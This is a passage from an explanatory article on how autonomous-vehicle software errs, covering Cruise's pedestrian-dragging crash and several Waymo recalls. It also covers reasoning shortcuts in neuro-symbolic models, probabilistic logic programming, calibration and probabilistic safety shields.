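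According to Exponent, the car moved again because its software had classified the crash as a side collision, which called for pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The software misclassified the crash because its estimate of the woman's position was wrong at the moment of impact. Koopman adds that the car's body largely hid her from its lidar.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so pulling over should have required no movement. But the stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software calculated that the car had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

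On this account, the car moved only because both facts were wrong. If the software had recognised a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop regardless of the map. If the map had been right, the car would have stayed where it was even if the software had still reported a "side collision". Checking each fact separately for its effect on the decision would have missed the danger, as in the earlier example of a red light and a pedestrian. A better detector would not have removed the map error.

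The label mattered less in this crash than in Tempe. About two seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software lost track of her, and after that it classified her only intermittently. But it still detected an object in the road and braked for it as a possible person. Exponent found that the intermittent label did not contribute to the car's later movement either, because the software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if the car had hit a pedestrian. Designers can make a label error harmless by giving every possible label the same cautious response, but in this crash that did not prevent an error about position from affecting what the car did.

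A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time the car was moving, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion and one wheel spun. About two seconds later, the mismatch between wheel speeds put the system into a degraded state that made it stop. The pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel-speed check limited the injury even though the software had no representation of a person under the car.

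Koopman also objects to the rule itself. He argues that a car that has just hit something should not move until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who may be under the car. In logic programming terms, this requires explicit negation, meaning positive evidence that nobody is under the car. He would have had the car wait for its remote operators, who connected within five seconds, but by then it had already begun to pull over. He suggests that Cruise may have preferred to move quickly because its cars had been heavily criticized for blocking traffic. The crash therefore appears to have involved a faulty rule as well as incorrect facts.

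The car's behavior before the crash raises a separate question about its rules. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was walking through its lane, because a learned model predicted, correctly, that she would be gone before it arrived. But Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left less time to react when she came back. The software also checked whether the predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman conflicted with the car's own path, but it had no rule for checking them against each other, even though it had the information it needed to predict the first collision.

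Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, since the Nissan hit her about two seconds before that. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the impact, but that an attentive one would not have driven on after it.

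Cruise's conduct after the crash is a reason to be cautious about companies' accounts of their own failures. According to Koopman, Cruise's reports of 3 and 11 October to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, left out the dragging. More than 100 employees knew of it by the time the company briefed regulators. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and filed a report that included the dragging.

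### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo owns the robotaxis it recalls, so it can update their software itself, and it often files the recall notice after finishing the update. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for example, is dated May 2025 but covers software that predates a November 2024 release. Waymo writes these notices itself, and it left the field for the defect's cause blank in its later filings on school buses, floods and construction zones. Outsiders learn about the causes from a sentence or two in the description of each defect.

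The most informative filing is Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which concerns school buses. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must wait. Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In these cases, the software determined that the car might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle, then "reasoned that it should proceed".

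The feature already existed, but Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only with an August 2025 software release, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way of a priority vehicle when it should have been waiting for a school bus. With the remedy, getting out of another vehicle's way no longer outranks staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

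This resembles the earlier example of a false ambulance that overrides a red light. The cars had begun to yield, so they had probably detected the bus. A second conclusion, apparently false, then outranked the correct one. Judging by the record, the system had both a wrong fact and a wrong ranking. The ranking caused no known trouble until a software change elsewhere began to supply the premise that triggered it. Developers who retested only the prediction model could have missed the fault, which lay in how an older rule used the model's output.

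The word "reasoned" is not evidence that Waymo's planner is a logic program, because the planner might represent a priority as a numerical weight or have learned it from examples. The filing doesn't specify which, but it does show that a system can fail the way a ranked set of rules would, whatever its internal form.

Waymo listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the behaviour. It finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, a month after NHTSA opened an investigation. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a media report of a single incident prompted that investigation.

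The problem continued after the update. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

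In this case, a person supplied the wrong fact. The new order of priority did not help, because a car that accepts that the signals are off has no reason to wait. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and it has not explained why the car needed a person's answer or what the car's own sensors indicated when the answer arrived. Even so, a car that asks a person to resolve an uncertain fact needs a rule for when to accept the answer. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus that morning.

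In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Either the new ranking is incomplete or other errors cause the same behaviour, as the wrong answer did in Austin.

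### Flooded roads

A car can also have the relevant fact and respond badly to it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo described the defect as a risk that, on faster roads, its cars may slow for such water without stopping.

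Of all the Waymo recalls, this one points most clearly to a wrong rule. The detection was correct, and a car that stops for any possibly impassable flood would have stayed out of the water. The word "potentially" leaves some doubt, though. If the software judged deep water unlikely, the underlying error may have been in that estimate, and slowing down may have been a sensible response to it. Waymo doesn't give the estimate or explain why the defect is limited to faster roads.

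Waymo's interim remedy restricted where and when its cars drive, using weather controls and map changes, to make them less likely to meet a flood on a fast road. It did not change how the cars detect floods or respond to them. According to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, the final remedy was still under development. Waymo can apply the restrictions without knowing which part of the software was at fault, but a car that meets an unexpected flood may respond as before.

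### Construction zones and closed lanes

Waymo was less definite about the cause of its next recall. It first reported the problem on 12 June 2026, according to NHTSA, and filed a fuller notice in July. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It gave two possible causes: the cars were wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

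Waymo's accounts of the individual events are a little clearer. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs, so these cases involved a missing fact. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking the closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo again uses "and/or" in its explanation of these cases.

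If a car fails to recognise a line of cones as a closure, changing the ranking of its rules won't help, because the rules receive no fact about it. A better detector won't help a car that recognises the closure but gives more weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in one, which offers some protection when recognition is uncertain. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

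Within months, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, citing the documents for recall 26E086. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of repeated entries into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, and in late November it filed the recall, which covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

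According to Claims Journal, Waymo attributed the incidents to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a software remedy. That description doesn't make clear whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them but gave them too little weight. The recurrence shows that the June changes were not enough, but the new incidents may have had different causes from the earlier ones.

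In one incident that autumn, the problem may instead have been that the software had no suitable category for the situation. A Waymo car came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic. It tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that the police were imposing a temporary speed limit that no sign displayed. A perception module could report every police car's position and speed correctly and still omit the fact that the police were holding back traffic. If a symbolic system has no predicate such as `police_holding_traffic`, its rules may treat a roadblock as a slow vehicle with space beside it. Nobody has published enough about Waymo's software to show whether this happened.

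### Police hand signals

Waymo's other November recall, filed the same day, concerns junctions where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall.

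These accounts are consistent with a system dropping a fact that was still true. They don't establish whether the software lost the command, misread a later gesture or gave more weight to something else, such as a green light. But a simple logic program could easily fail in the same circumstances.

```
stop(T) :- signal(halt, T).
```

This rule makes the car stop in any frame where it sees an officer signalling it to halt. If a truck hides the officer in the next frame, no new `signal` fact arrives, and the rule no longer makes the car stop. Every fact perception reported is correct, but the rule wrongly treats the command as lasting only while the gesture is visible. Two more rules can make the command persist.

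```
halted(T) :- signal(halt, T).
halted(T) :- frame(T), halted(T-1), not signal(proceed, T).
```

With `stop(T) :- halted(T)` in place of the original rule, the car stays stopped until it sees a signal to proceed. But negation as failure now makes the car wait indefinitely if the truck is still in the way when the officer waves the car on, or if the officer leaves without signalling. The programmer has to add another rule for when the command expires or when to ask for help, and a remote assistant who answers may be wrong, as in Austin.

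## Symbols that learn the wrong meaning while the decisions look right

A perception module can also learn the wrong meaning for a symbol during training. If a network learns to report a red light whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car still stops for every pedestrian, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the mistake. In their overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call this a reasoning shortcut, where a network learns the wrong meaning for a symbol but still gets the right final answers in training.

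Shortcuts usually arise because labeling the symbols takes a lot of work. Someone has to mark every pedestrian, light and sign in thousands of frames, whereas the correct decision needs only a label or two per frame. Some researchers therefore train the network on the decisions alone and rely on the rules to give the symbols their meanings.

### Training through the rules

In a system of this kind, the perception module is a concept extractor, a neural network that turns an image into probabilities for named concepts such as "red light" and "pedestrian". The reasoner is an inference layer that applies rules to those probabilities to calculate the probability of each decision. People write these rules, called the prior knowledge, in advance, and training does not change them.

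Suppose the only rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise to go. For a frame with a red light and nobody on the road, the extractor gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the inference layer treats these as independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. The frame's label is "stop", so training pushes this probability toward 1. If the extractor had instead given 0.2 for a red light and 0.9 for a pedestrian, the probability of "stop" and the training score would have been the same.

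The symbols' names do not affect training. A programmer who writes `ped(T)` expects it to mean that a pedestrian is present, but training would run the same way if the symbol were named `x2`.

### Counting the meanings that fit

Let g be the true combination of concepts in a scene, and β(g) the decision the rules give for it. A remapping α replaces each true combination with the one the extractor outputs. α is a deterministic shortcut if it changes at least one combination but β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. The extractor then gets some combinations wrong, always in the same way, but the rules still give the correct decision for every training scene.

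Two concepts give four possible scenes. The car may go only when the road is clear, so the extractor must report that scene correctly. The other three scenes all lead to "stop", so the extractor can report each as any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings that keep every label right, and only one is intended. The table shows the intended remapping and two of the 26 shortcuts.

| True scene | Intended report | Swapped meanings | Everything is a red light |
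| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear road | Clear road | Clear road | Clear road |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light |

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) derived the general formula for the number of remappings that leave every decision correct in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. If the data cover every combination of symbol values and the network can learn any remapping, each decision that follows from M combinations multiplies that number by M^M.

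More data of the same kind can't rule out any of these remappings, because the data already include every possible scene. Leaving scenes out makes the problem worse. If the data never showed a red light and a pedestrian together, 36 remappings would fit, and 9 of them would map that scene to a clear road. These counts aren't probabilities, since a real network may learn some remappings much more easily than others.

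If each symbol can depend only on its own feature of the scene, however, only the intended remapping remains. On a clear road, both symbols must be false, or the car would stop. If a red light then appears, the pedestrian symbol stays false because its own feature hasn't changed, so the red-light symbol must become true to make the car stop. The same argument fixes the meaning of the pedestrian symbol.

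### When someone changes the rules

A shortcut does no harm as long as the car meets familiar scenes and keeps the same rules, because its decisions are as good as those of a correct system. The overview's example of harm is an autonomous ambulance that may pass a red light in an emergency, provided no pedestrian is in the way. In ASP, its rules could be:

```
stop(T) :- light(red, T), not emergency(T).
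stop(T) :- ped(T).
go(T)   :- frame(T), not stop(T).
```

Suppose the ambulance reuses an extractor that reports every pedestrian as a red light. On an ordinary trip, a pedestrian produces the fact `light(red, 12)`, and the ambulance stops. In an emergency, the first rule no longer applies and the second rule has no `ped` fact to match, so the program derives `go(12)` and the ambulance drives towards the pedestrian. Of the 27 remappings, 15 cause this in at least one scene.

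Shortcuts therefore undermine the advantage of changing the rules without retraining the network, because the new rules may turn a hidden error into a dangerous decision.

### Label accuracy beside concept accuracy

The best evidence from real roads comes from BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam frames labeled with four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and 21 concepts that explain them. In a 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues trained a system on about 16,000 of these frames using DeepProbLog, a language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic. The table gives average F1 scores on the test frames. A perfect score is 100, and both misses and false positives lower it.

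| What the system learned from | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, plus a term that encourages varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

A developer who chose among these systems by action score would pick the second, even though its concepts are much worse than those of the systems trained with concept labels. For some actions, the system trained on action labels alone reported the same combination of concepts for every scene.

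Shortcuts cause only part of the concept error. Even with concept labels, the score reached only about 60, partly because many of the dataset's left-turn labels are wrong. The score of 39.4 should therefore be compared with 60 rather than 100.

An arithmetic puzzle from the same paper shows the effect more clearly. A network reads two handwritten digits, but its training labels give only their sum, and the training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. One method got almost every sum right but misread almost every digit, scoring 99.3 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits.

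*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) collects such tasks in a benchmark called rsbench. It includes this puzzle, BDD-OIA, and a synthetic driving task called SDD-OIA, which can also generate scenes unlike those in training. The team concluded that learning good concepts is far from solved, both for systems with explicit rules and for purely neural ones.

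### Why tests and proofs miss the fault

An ordinary test set contains the same kinds of scenes as the training set and checks the same decisions. A shortcut leaves those decisions unchanged, so training doesn't remove it and testing doesn't detect it.

Formal verification misses it for a different reason. A proof that the ambulance always stops for a pedestrian shows only that it stops whenever `ped` is true. Some verification tools include the neural network in the proof, but they still use the extractor's definition of "pedestrian", so if that definition is wrong, the property they verify is wrong too.

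The system's explanations are wrong too. When it stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason, which could lead a developer to inspect the wrong part of the software.

The most direct check is to label the concepts in some test frames and compare the labels with the extractor's output. Without such labels, developers can train several extractors on the same decisions and see whether their concepts agree. Disagreement reveals a problem, but the extractors may also agree because they all learned the same wrong meaning.

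Developers can also check a task for shortcuts before training. The countrss tool in rsbench estimates how many deterministic shortcuts the rules and data allow, assuming that the network processes separate features separately. The overview describes a procedure by Takemura and colleagues (2026) that uses ASP to check whether the rules allow only the intended meaning. BDD-OIA would not pass such a check without further restrictions. For an unrestricted network, the 2023 formula gives a shortcut count with more than 900 digits.

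### What the theory rules out and what it guarantees

According to a theorem in the overview, if the rules map more than one combination of concepts to the same decision, decision labels alone can't single out the correct extractor, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. The theorem assumes that the true concepts contain everything needed to determine the decision, and that the network can learn any mapping from images to concepts. Yang and colleagues (2024) show in a related result that the concept error can then grow without limit while the decision error is zero. The rule about red lights and pedestrians meets the theorem's condition because three combinations lead to "stop".

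Wang and colleagues (2023) obtained a positive result by requiring that the input divide into separate parts and that the same network read each part. Suppose a junction has two signal heads, and the car must stop if either is red. "Both red" and "neither red" lead to different decisions, as the theorem requires. With enough training frames, a network that gets all the decisions right will probably also read the individual heads correctly. The theorem also assumes that some network of the chosen type can get every decision right, and that this type of network has limited complexity.

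The guarantee can require a lot of data. Halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many frames with two heads and eight times as many with three. The guarantee also depends on the rule. If the car had to stop only when exactly one of two heads was red, a network could read every red head as non-red and every non-red head as red without changing any decision.

A further theorem covers networks that split probability between several wrong meanings. For many inference layers, including DeepProbLog's, any network that fits the decision labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts if the task allows no deterministic shortcuts. The theorem assumes that each image has exactly one correct set of concepts, which may not hold for a half-hidden pedestrian in heavy rain.

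### Remedies and their costs

The number of possible shortcuts depends on the rules, the scenes in the data, what the training score measures and what the network can learn. Changing any of these can reduce the number of shortcuts. The counts below are for the rule about red lights and pedestrians, with all four scenes in the data.

| Change to training | Remappings that still fit |
| --- | --- |
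| None | 27 |
| Label both concepts in one of the three "stop" scenes | 9 |
| Require a different report for each scene | 6 |
| Label pedestrians in every scene | 4 |
| Add emergency decisions as a second task | 4 |
| Let each symbol depend only on its own feature | 1 |
| Label both concepts in all three "stop" scenes | 1 |

Concept labels are the most dependable remedy, but they take a lot of work to produce. Labelling 21 concepts in 16,000 frames takes 336,000 yes-or-no judgements. In the worst case, a very flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts, and 21 concepts have about two million combinations. Developers can reduce the work by labelling only the concepts that matter most. In the example, labelling pedestrians alone leaves four remappings, but the pedestrian symbol is correct in all of them.

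*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer labels, in which the network compares each new input with a few labelled examples of each concept. It reports significantly better concepts on BDD-OIA. The method works only if examples of the same concept form distinct clusters in the network's internal representation. The overview compares ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them on BDD-OIA, including this one and full concept labels, and none had removed every shortcut.

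Training on several tasks at once can replace some of the labels. If the ambulance's extractor also learns from correct emergency decisions, it must distinguish pedestrians from red lights, because only pedestrians make the ambulance stop in an emergency. In another of the 2023 digit experiments, concept scores were close to zero when the network learned only addition, and above 98 when it learned addition and multiplication together. But developers must find and label suitable tasks, and a badly chosen second task can leave other shortcuts in place.

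A separated architecture needs no extra labels. Marconato and colleagues tested it in 2023 on two simple tasks whose training data covered every combination. Among models that fitted the labels well, none with separation had learned a shortcut, compared with 83% to 100% of those without it, depending on the method and task. But the digit puzzle with only 16 pairs already used separation, so separation isn't enough when the data leave out too many combinations.

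Separation is also harder in a street scene because the system must first find each object's part of the image, and mistakes at that stage affect every later one. Traffic lights are easier when a map gives their positions, as in Autoware, because a classifier that receives only the part of the image around the light can't use a pedestrian elsewhere as evidence that the light is red.

Requiring a different report for each scene prevents the network from merging concepts, but the network can still swap them. Developers usually enforce this by making the system reconstruct the image from its concepts, which is difficult with images of real traffic.

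*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that leaves the shortcuts in place but aims to lower the system's confidence in the affected symbols. Marconato and colleagues found that standard systems are highly confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly. BEARS trains several extractors on the same decisions and rewards them for disagreeing about the concepts. One extractor might label both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, while another labels both as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs gives each of these two symbols a probability of 0.5, but the extractors still agree about green lights.

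The system has to average the extractors' complete reports. When a pedestrian is on the road, one extractor reports only a red light and the other only a pedestrian, so both reports lead to "stop". If the system kept only a probability of 0.5 for each symbol and treated the two as independent, it would calculate a 25% chance that neither was present and the car could go.

According to the overview, an ensemble of five to ten extractors is enough in practice, but developers have to train and run all of them. Annotators can use the ensemble's uncertainty to decide which concepts to label first. It helps the car on the road only if the reasoner can use it, which a reasoner that accepts only true or false facts cannot do.

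### Which systems are exposed

A system may learn the wrong meanings for its symbols if it learns them from final decisions and nothing in training measures whether they are correct. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) finds this risk in many architectures, and the overview shows that systems based on probabilistic logic, fuzzy logic and abduction have the same deterministic shortcuts. Systems that also learn their rules can go wrong in more ways, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept. Even with concept labels, these systems may learn the wrong rules.

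A related fault can occur when developers use a rule mainly as a training penalty. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian can't break the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

The crash and recall records contain no clear case of a reasoning shortcut, and robotaxi companies publish too little about their training for anyone to tell whether their cars are vulnerable to one. The evidence so far comes from datasets and benchmarks.

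A detector that learns from labelled objects is less likely to learn the wrong meaning for a symbol. If it reports a pedestrian as a red light, that counts as an error because it doesn't match the label, even though either one would make the car stop. The detector can still miss pedestrians or rely on misleading cues, such as a crosswalk, but the driving rules don't hide these mistakes during training.

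This protection covers only the symbols that have labels. In the BDD-OIA experiments, the extractor received image features from a detector trained on labelled objects but still learned poor concepts from them. A driving system could have the same problem if it detects traffic lights with a well-trained detector but learns from driving decisions which lane each light controls.

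## Giving the reasoner probabilities instead of facts

A neural detector usually gives each report a score between 0 and 1. If the reasoner accepts only true or false facts, developers choose a threshold, and the system discards every report below it and treats the rest as certain. The reasoner then can't distinguish a report that barely passed the threshold from one with a high score, as with Autoware's traffic-light rule.

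Thresholding also keeps weak evidence from adding up. Suppose the detector reports three possible pedestrians on a crossing, each with a probability of 0.3. If the reports are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But all three fall below a threshold of 0.5, so the reasoner receives a scene with no pedestrians on the crossing.

Converting detections to facts also discards the detector's second choices, which are sometimes right. *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) describes a network trained to read images of Sudoku boards. After training on 15 boards, it read every cell correctly on 15% of test boards. When an ASP solver used the network's probabilities for every digit and rejected readings that broke the rules or had no solution, the figure rose to 71%. Road scenes have far fewer strict rules than Sudoku, so the gain there is likely to be smaller.

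### How probabilistic logic works

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) describes a language in which each fact has a probability that a neural network can supply. The crossing program might look like this, with negation written as in ASP.

```
0.9 :: light(green, 12).
0.1 :: ped(12).
go(T) :- light(green, T), not ped(T).
```

Each fact is either true or false, so the two facts give four possible worlds. The weight of a world is the product of the probabilities that its true facts are true and its false facts are false.

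| Green light? | Pedestrian? | Weight | Does `go(12)` hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | No |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | No |

The probability of a conclusion is the total weight of the worlds in which it holds, so `go(12)` has a probability of 0.81.

NeurASP does the same in ASP. A programmer lists the possible outcomes of a network's reading, such as red, amber and green, and the solver must choose exactly one, so a light can't be both red and green in the same world. If the rules allow several answer sets for one combination of readings, NeurASP divides that combination's weight equally among them.

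Negation as failure still applies within each world. Probabilities help with doubtful detections, but if the network produces no candidate for a pedestrian, the program has no fact to attach a probability to, and the pedestrian is absent from every world.

### From a probability to a decision

If the light is certainly green and the probability of a pedestrian is 0.1, the program gives `go(12)` a probability of 0.9. A system that acted on the most probable conclusion would go, as it would with a threshold of 0.5.

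The result changes when the system takes penalties into account. If a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and a delay has a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for going and 1 for stopping, so the car should stop. Going has the lower expected penalty only if the probability of a pedestrian is below 0.001.

For a single fact and a single decision, this calculation amounts to a threshold of 0.001 instead of 0.5, which a programmer could build in directly. But the same fact often affects several decisions. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a pedestrian may justify slowing down but would rarely justify swerving into the next lane. If the reasoner keeps the probability, each decision can have its own break-even point, and several doubtful facts can jointly influence a decision.

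### Why the scores must be calibrated

If the network is overconfident and outputs 0.0005 for the same pedestrian, the calculated cost of going falls to 0.5, and the car goes. The true probability is still 0.1 and the true expected cost 100. The method therefore depends on calibration, the match between the probabilities a model outputs and how often it is right. When a calibrated network outputs 0.1 for a crossing, there is a pedestrian on it about one time in ten.

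A network's score doesn't automatically have this property. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that an output kept between 0 and 1 has the range of a probability but not necessarily the meaning of one. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) describes misleading confidence scores in safety-critical scenes as a basic problem in driving perception.

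In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed two vision-language models, Qwen and Cosmos, camera images from the CARLA simulator with the car's planned path drawn on them. They asked the models to judge whether following the path for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. The team wanted to flag at least 90% of the colliding paths, but when it treated the models' raw scores as calibrated probabilities, it flagged 20% with Qwen and 78% with Cosmos.

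Calibration is hardest to check at the low probabilities that matter most here. If a network assigns a probability of 0.0005 to a pedestrian being present at each of 20,000 crossings, about 10 crossings should contain one if it is well calibrated, compared with about 20 if the true rate is at the break-even point of 0.001. To tell these cases apart, developers need to label a very large number of crossings that look empty.

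### When the facts depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of several facts gives the correct joint probability only if the facts are independent given the image. Suppose a car can avoid a crash by moving into the left lane or onto the shoulder, each is blocked with a probability of 0.1, and a collision carries a penalty of 1,000. If the two are independent, the probability that both are blocked is 0.01, and the expected penalty is 10. But if a single queue of traffic would block both, the probability is 0.1 and the expected penalty is 100.

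Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. If a car must stop when either half of a crossing is occupied, and each half has a 10% chance of being occupied, independence gives a 19% chance that the car must stop. If the two halves are always occupied together, the actual chance is 10%.

An extra fact can represent the shared cause.

```
0.1 :: queue(12).
blocked(left, T)     :- queue(T).
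blocked(shoulder, T) :- queue(T).
```

The program now gives the correct probability of 0.1 that both are blocked. Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice, which other kinds of probabilistic model don't make. But a programmer has to anticipate the queue to add it.

Assuming that facts are independent can also make a network overconfident during training. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) consider a network that outputs separate probabilities for a red and a green light, with a rule that both can't be on. If the network can't tell which is on, it should give "only red" and "only green" a probability of 0.5 each. But if the two facts are treated as independent, giving each light a probability of 0.5 means a 25% chance that both are on, which breaks the rule. The only way to satisfy the rule completely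 is to set one light's probability to zero. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that training on such rules favours this unjustified certainty. Treating the colour as one fact with several outcomes, as in NeurASP, solves the problem for a single light, but not for a rule that links a light and a pedestrian.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, dispute this and attribute the bias to improper use of the method. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that the problem tested in that paper had no reasoning shortcuts. On a digit task that has one, 11 of 20 networks that treated facts as independent learned the wrong meanings and were highly confident in them. This argument is mainly about training, but van Krieken and colleagues also note that when something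 blocks part of a self-driving car's view, a model that treats facts as independent can't represent the true probabilities.

### Probabilistic shields

A shield is a component that screens the actions a learned driving policy proposes. An ordinary shield needs true or false facts and rejects any action that breaks a rule. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, built one that accepts probabilities and makes each action more or less likely according to how safe it is:

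new probability of an action = old probability × (chance that the action is safe ÷ average chance of safety under the old policy)

In the paper's example, an obstacle is ahead with a probability of 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with a probability of 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the policy were equally likely to accelerate or brake, and braking were perfectly safe, its average probability of being safe would be 0.64. The shield would then reduce the chance of accelerating from 50% to about 22%. According to the program's probabilities, the new policy is never less safe than the old one. But a 22% chance of accelerating towards a probable obstacle would be far too high on a road, so a real car would need a stricter rule for choosing the action.

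The team tested the shield in three simple simulations: two grid games with fires to avoid and a car-racing game in which the car had to stay off the grass. The neural sensors were more than 99% accurate. During training, agents with the probabilistic shield broke the safety rules 51.3% less often than agents with no shield and 24.5% less often than agents with a yes-or-no shield.

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the probabilities. With perfect sensors, where thresholding loses nothing, the gap between the two shields was about the same, at 25.7%. The gap probably also exists because the probabilistic shield changes how the policy learns, including from unsafe actions the policy never takes. In the racing game, the yes-or-no shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors didn't capture the car's inertia.

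### The cost of exact inference

The shield worked better when it looked further ahead, but the calculation quickly became too slow. In one of the grid games, looking one step ahead required 4 sensor facts and took 0.01 seconds. Three steps required 24 facts and took 0.66 seconds. Four steps required 40 facts and took 27 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 380 metres.

Every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible worlds, so 20 facts give about a million worlds and 40 give about a trillion. Solvers avoid listing them all by compiling the program into a circuit of additions and multiplications. According to *KLay* (2024), the time needed to evaluate such a circuit grows in proportion to its size. But compiling it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, and the circuit can become exponentially large. Developers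 can compile it in advance if the rules and the number of facts don't change, but that number changes constantly with the number of objects around a car.

One way to save time is to recalculate only what has changed. In *Right in Time*, Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2026) used probabilistic logic to work out where a drone may fly over 64 square kilometres of New York, given the map, ships and other drones. Recalculating everything for 40,000 locations took about 42 seconds. Storing intermediate results that depended on slowly changing data allowed about ten updates a second on a desktop processor, though updates took longer whenever new ship positions arrived. A car's surroundings may change too quickly for this method to save as much time.

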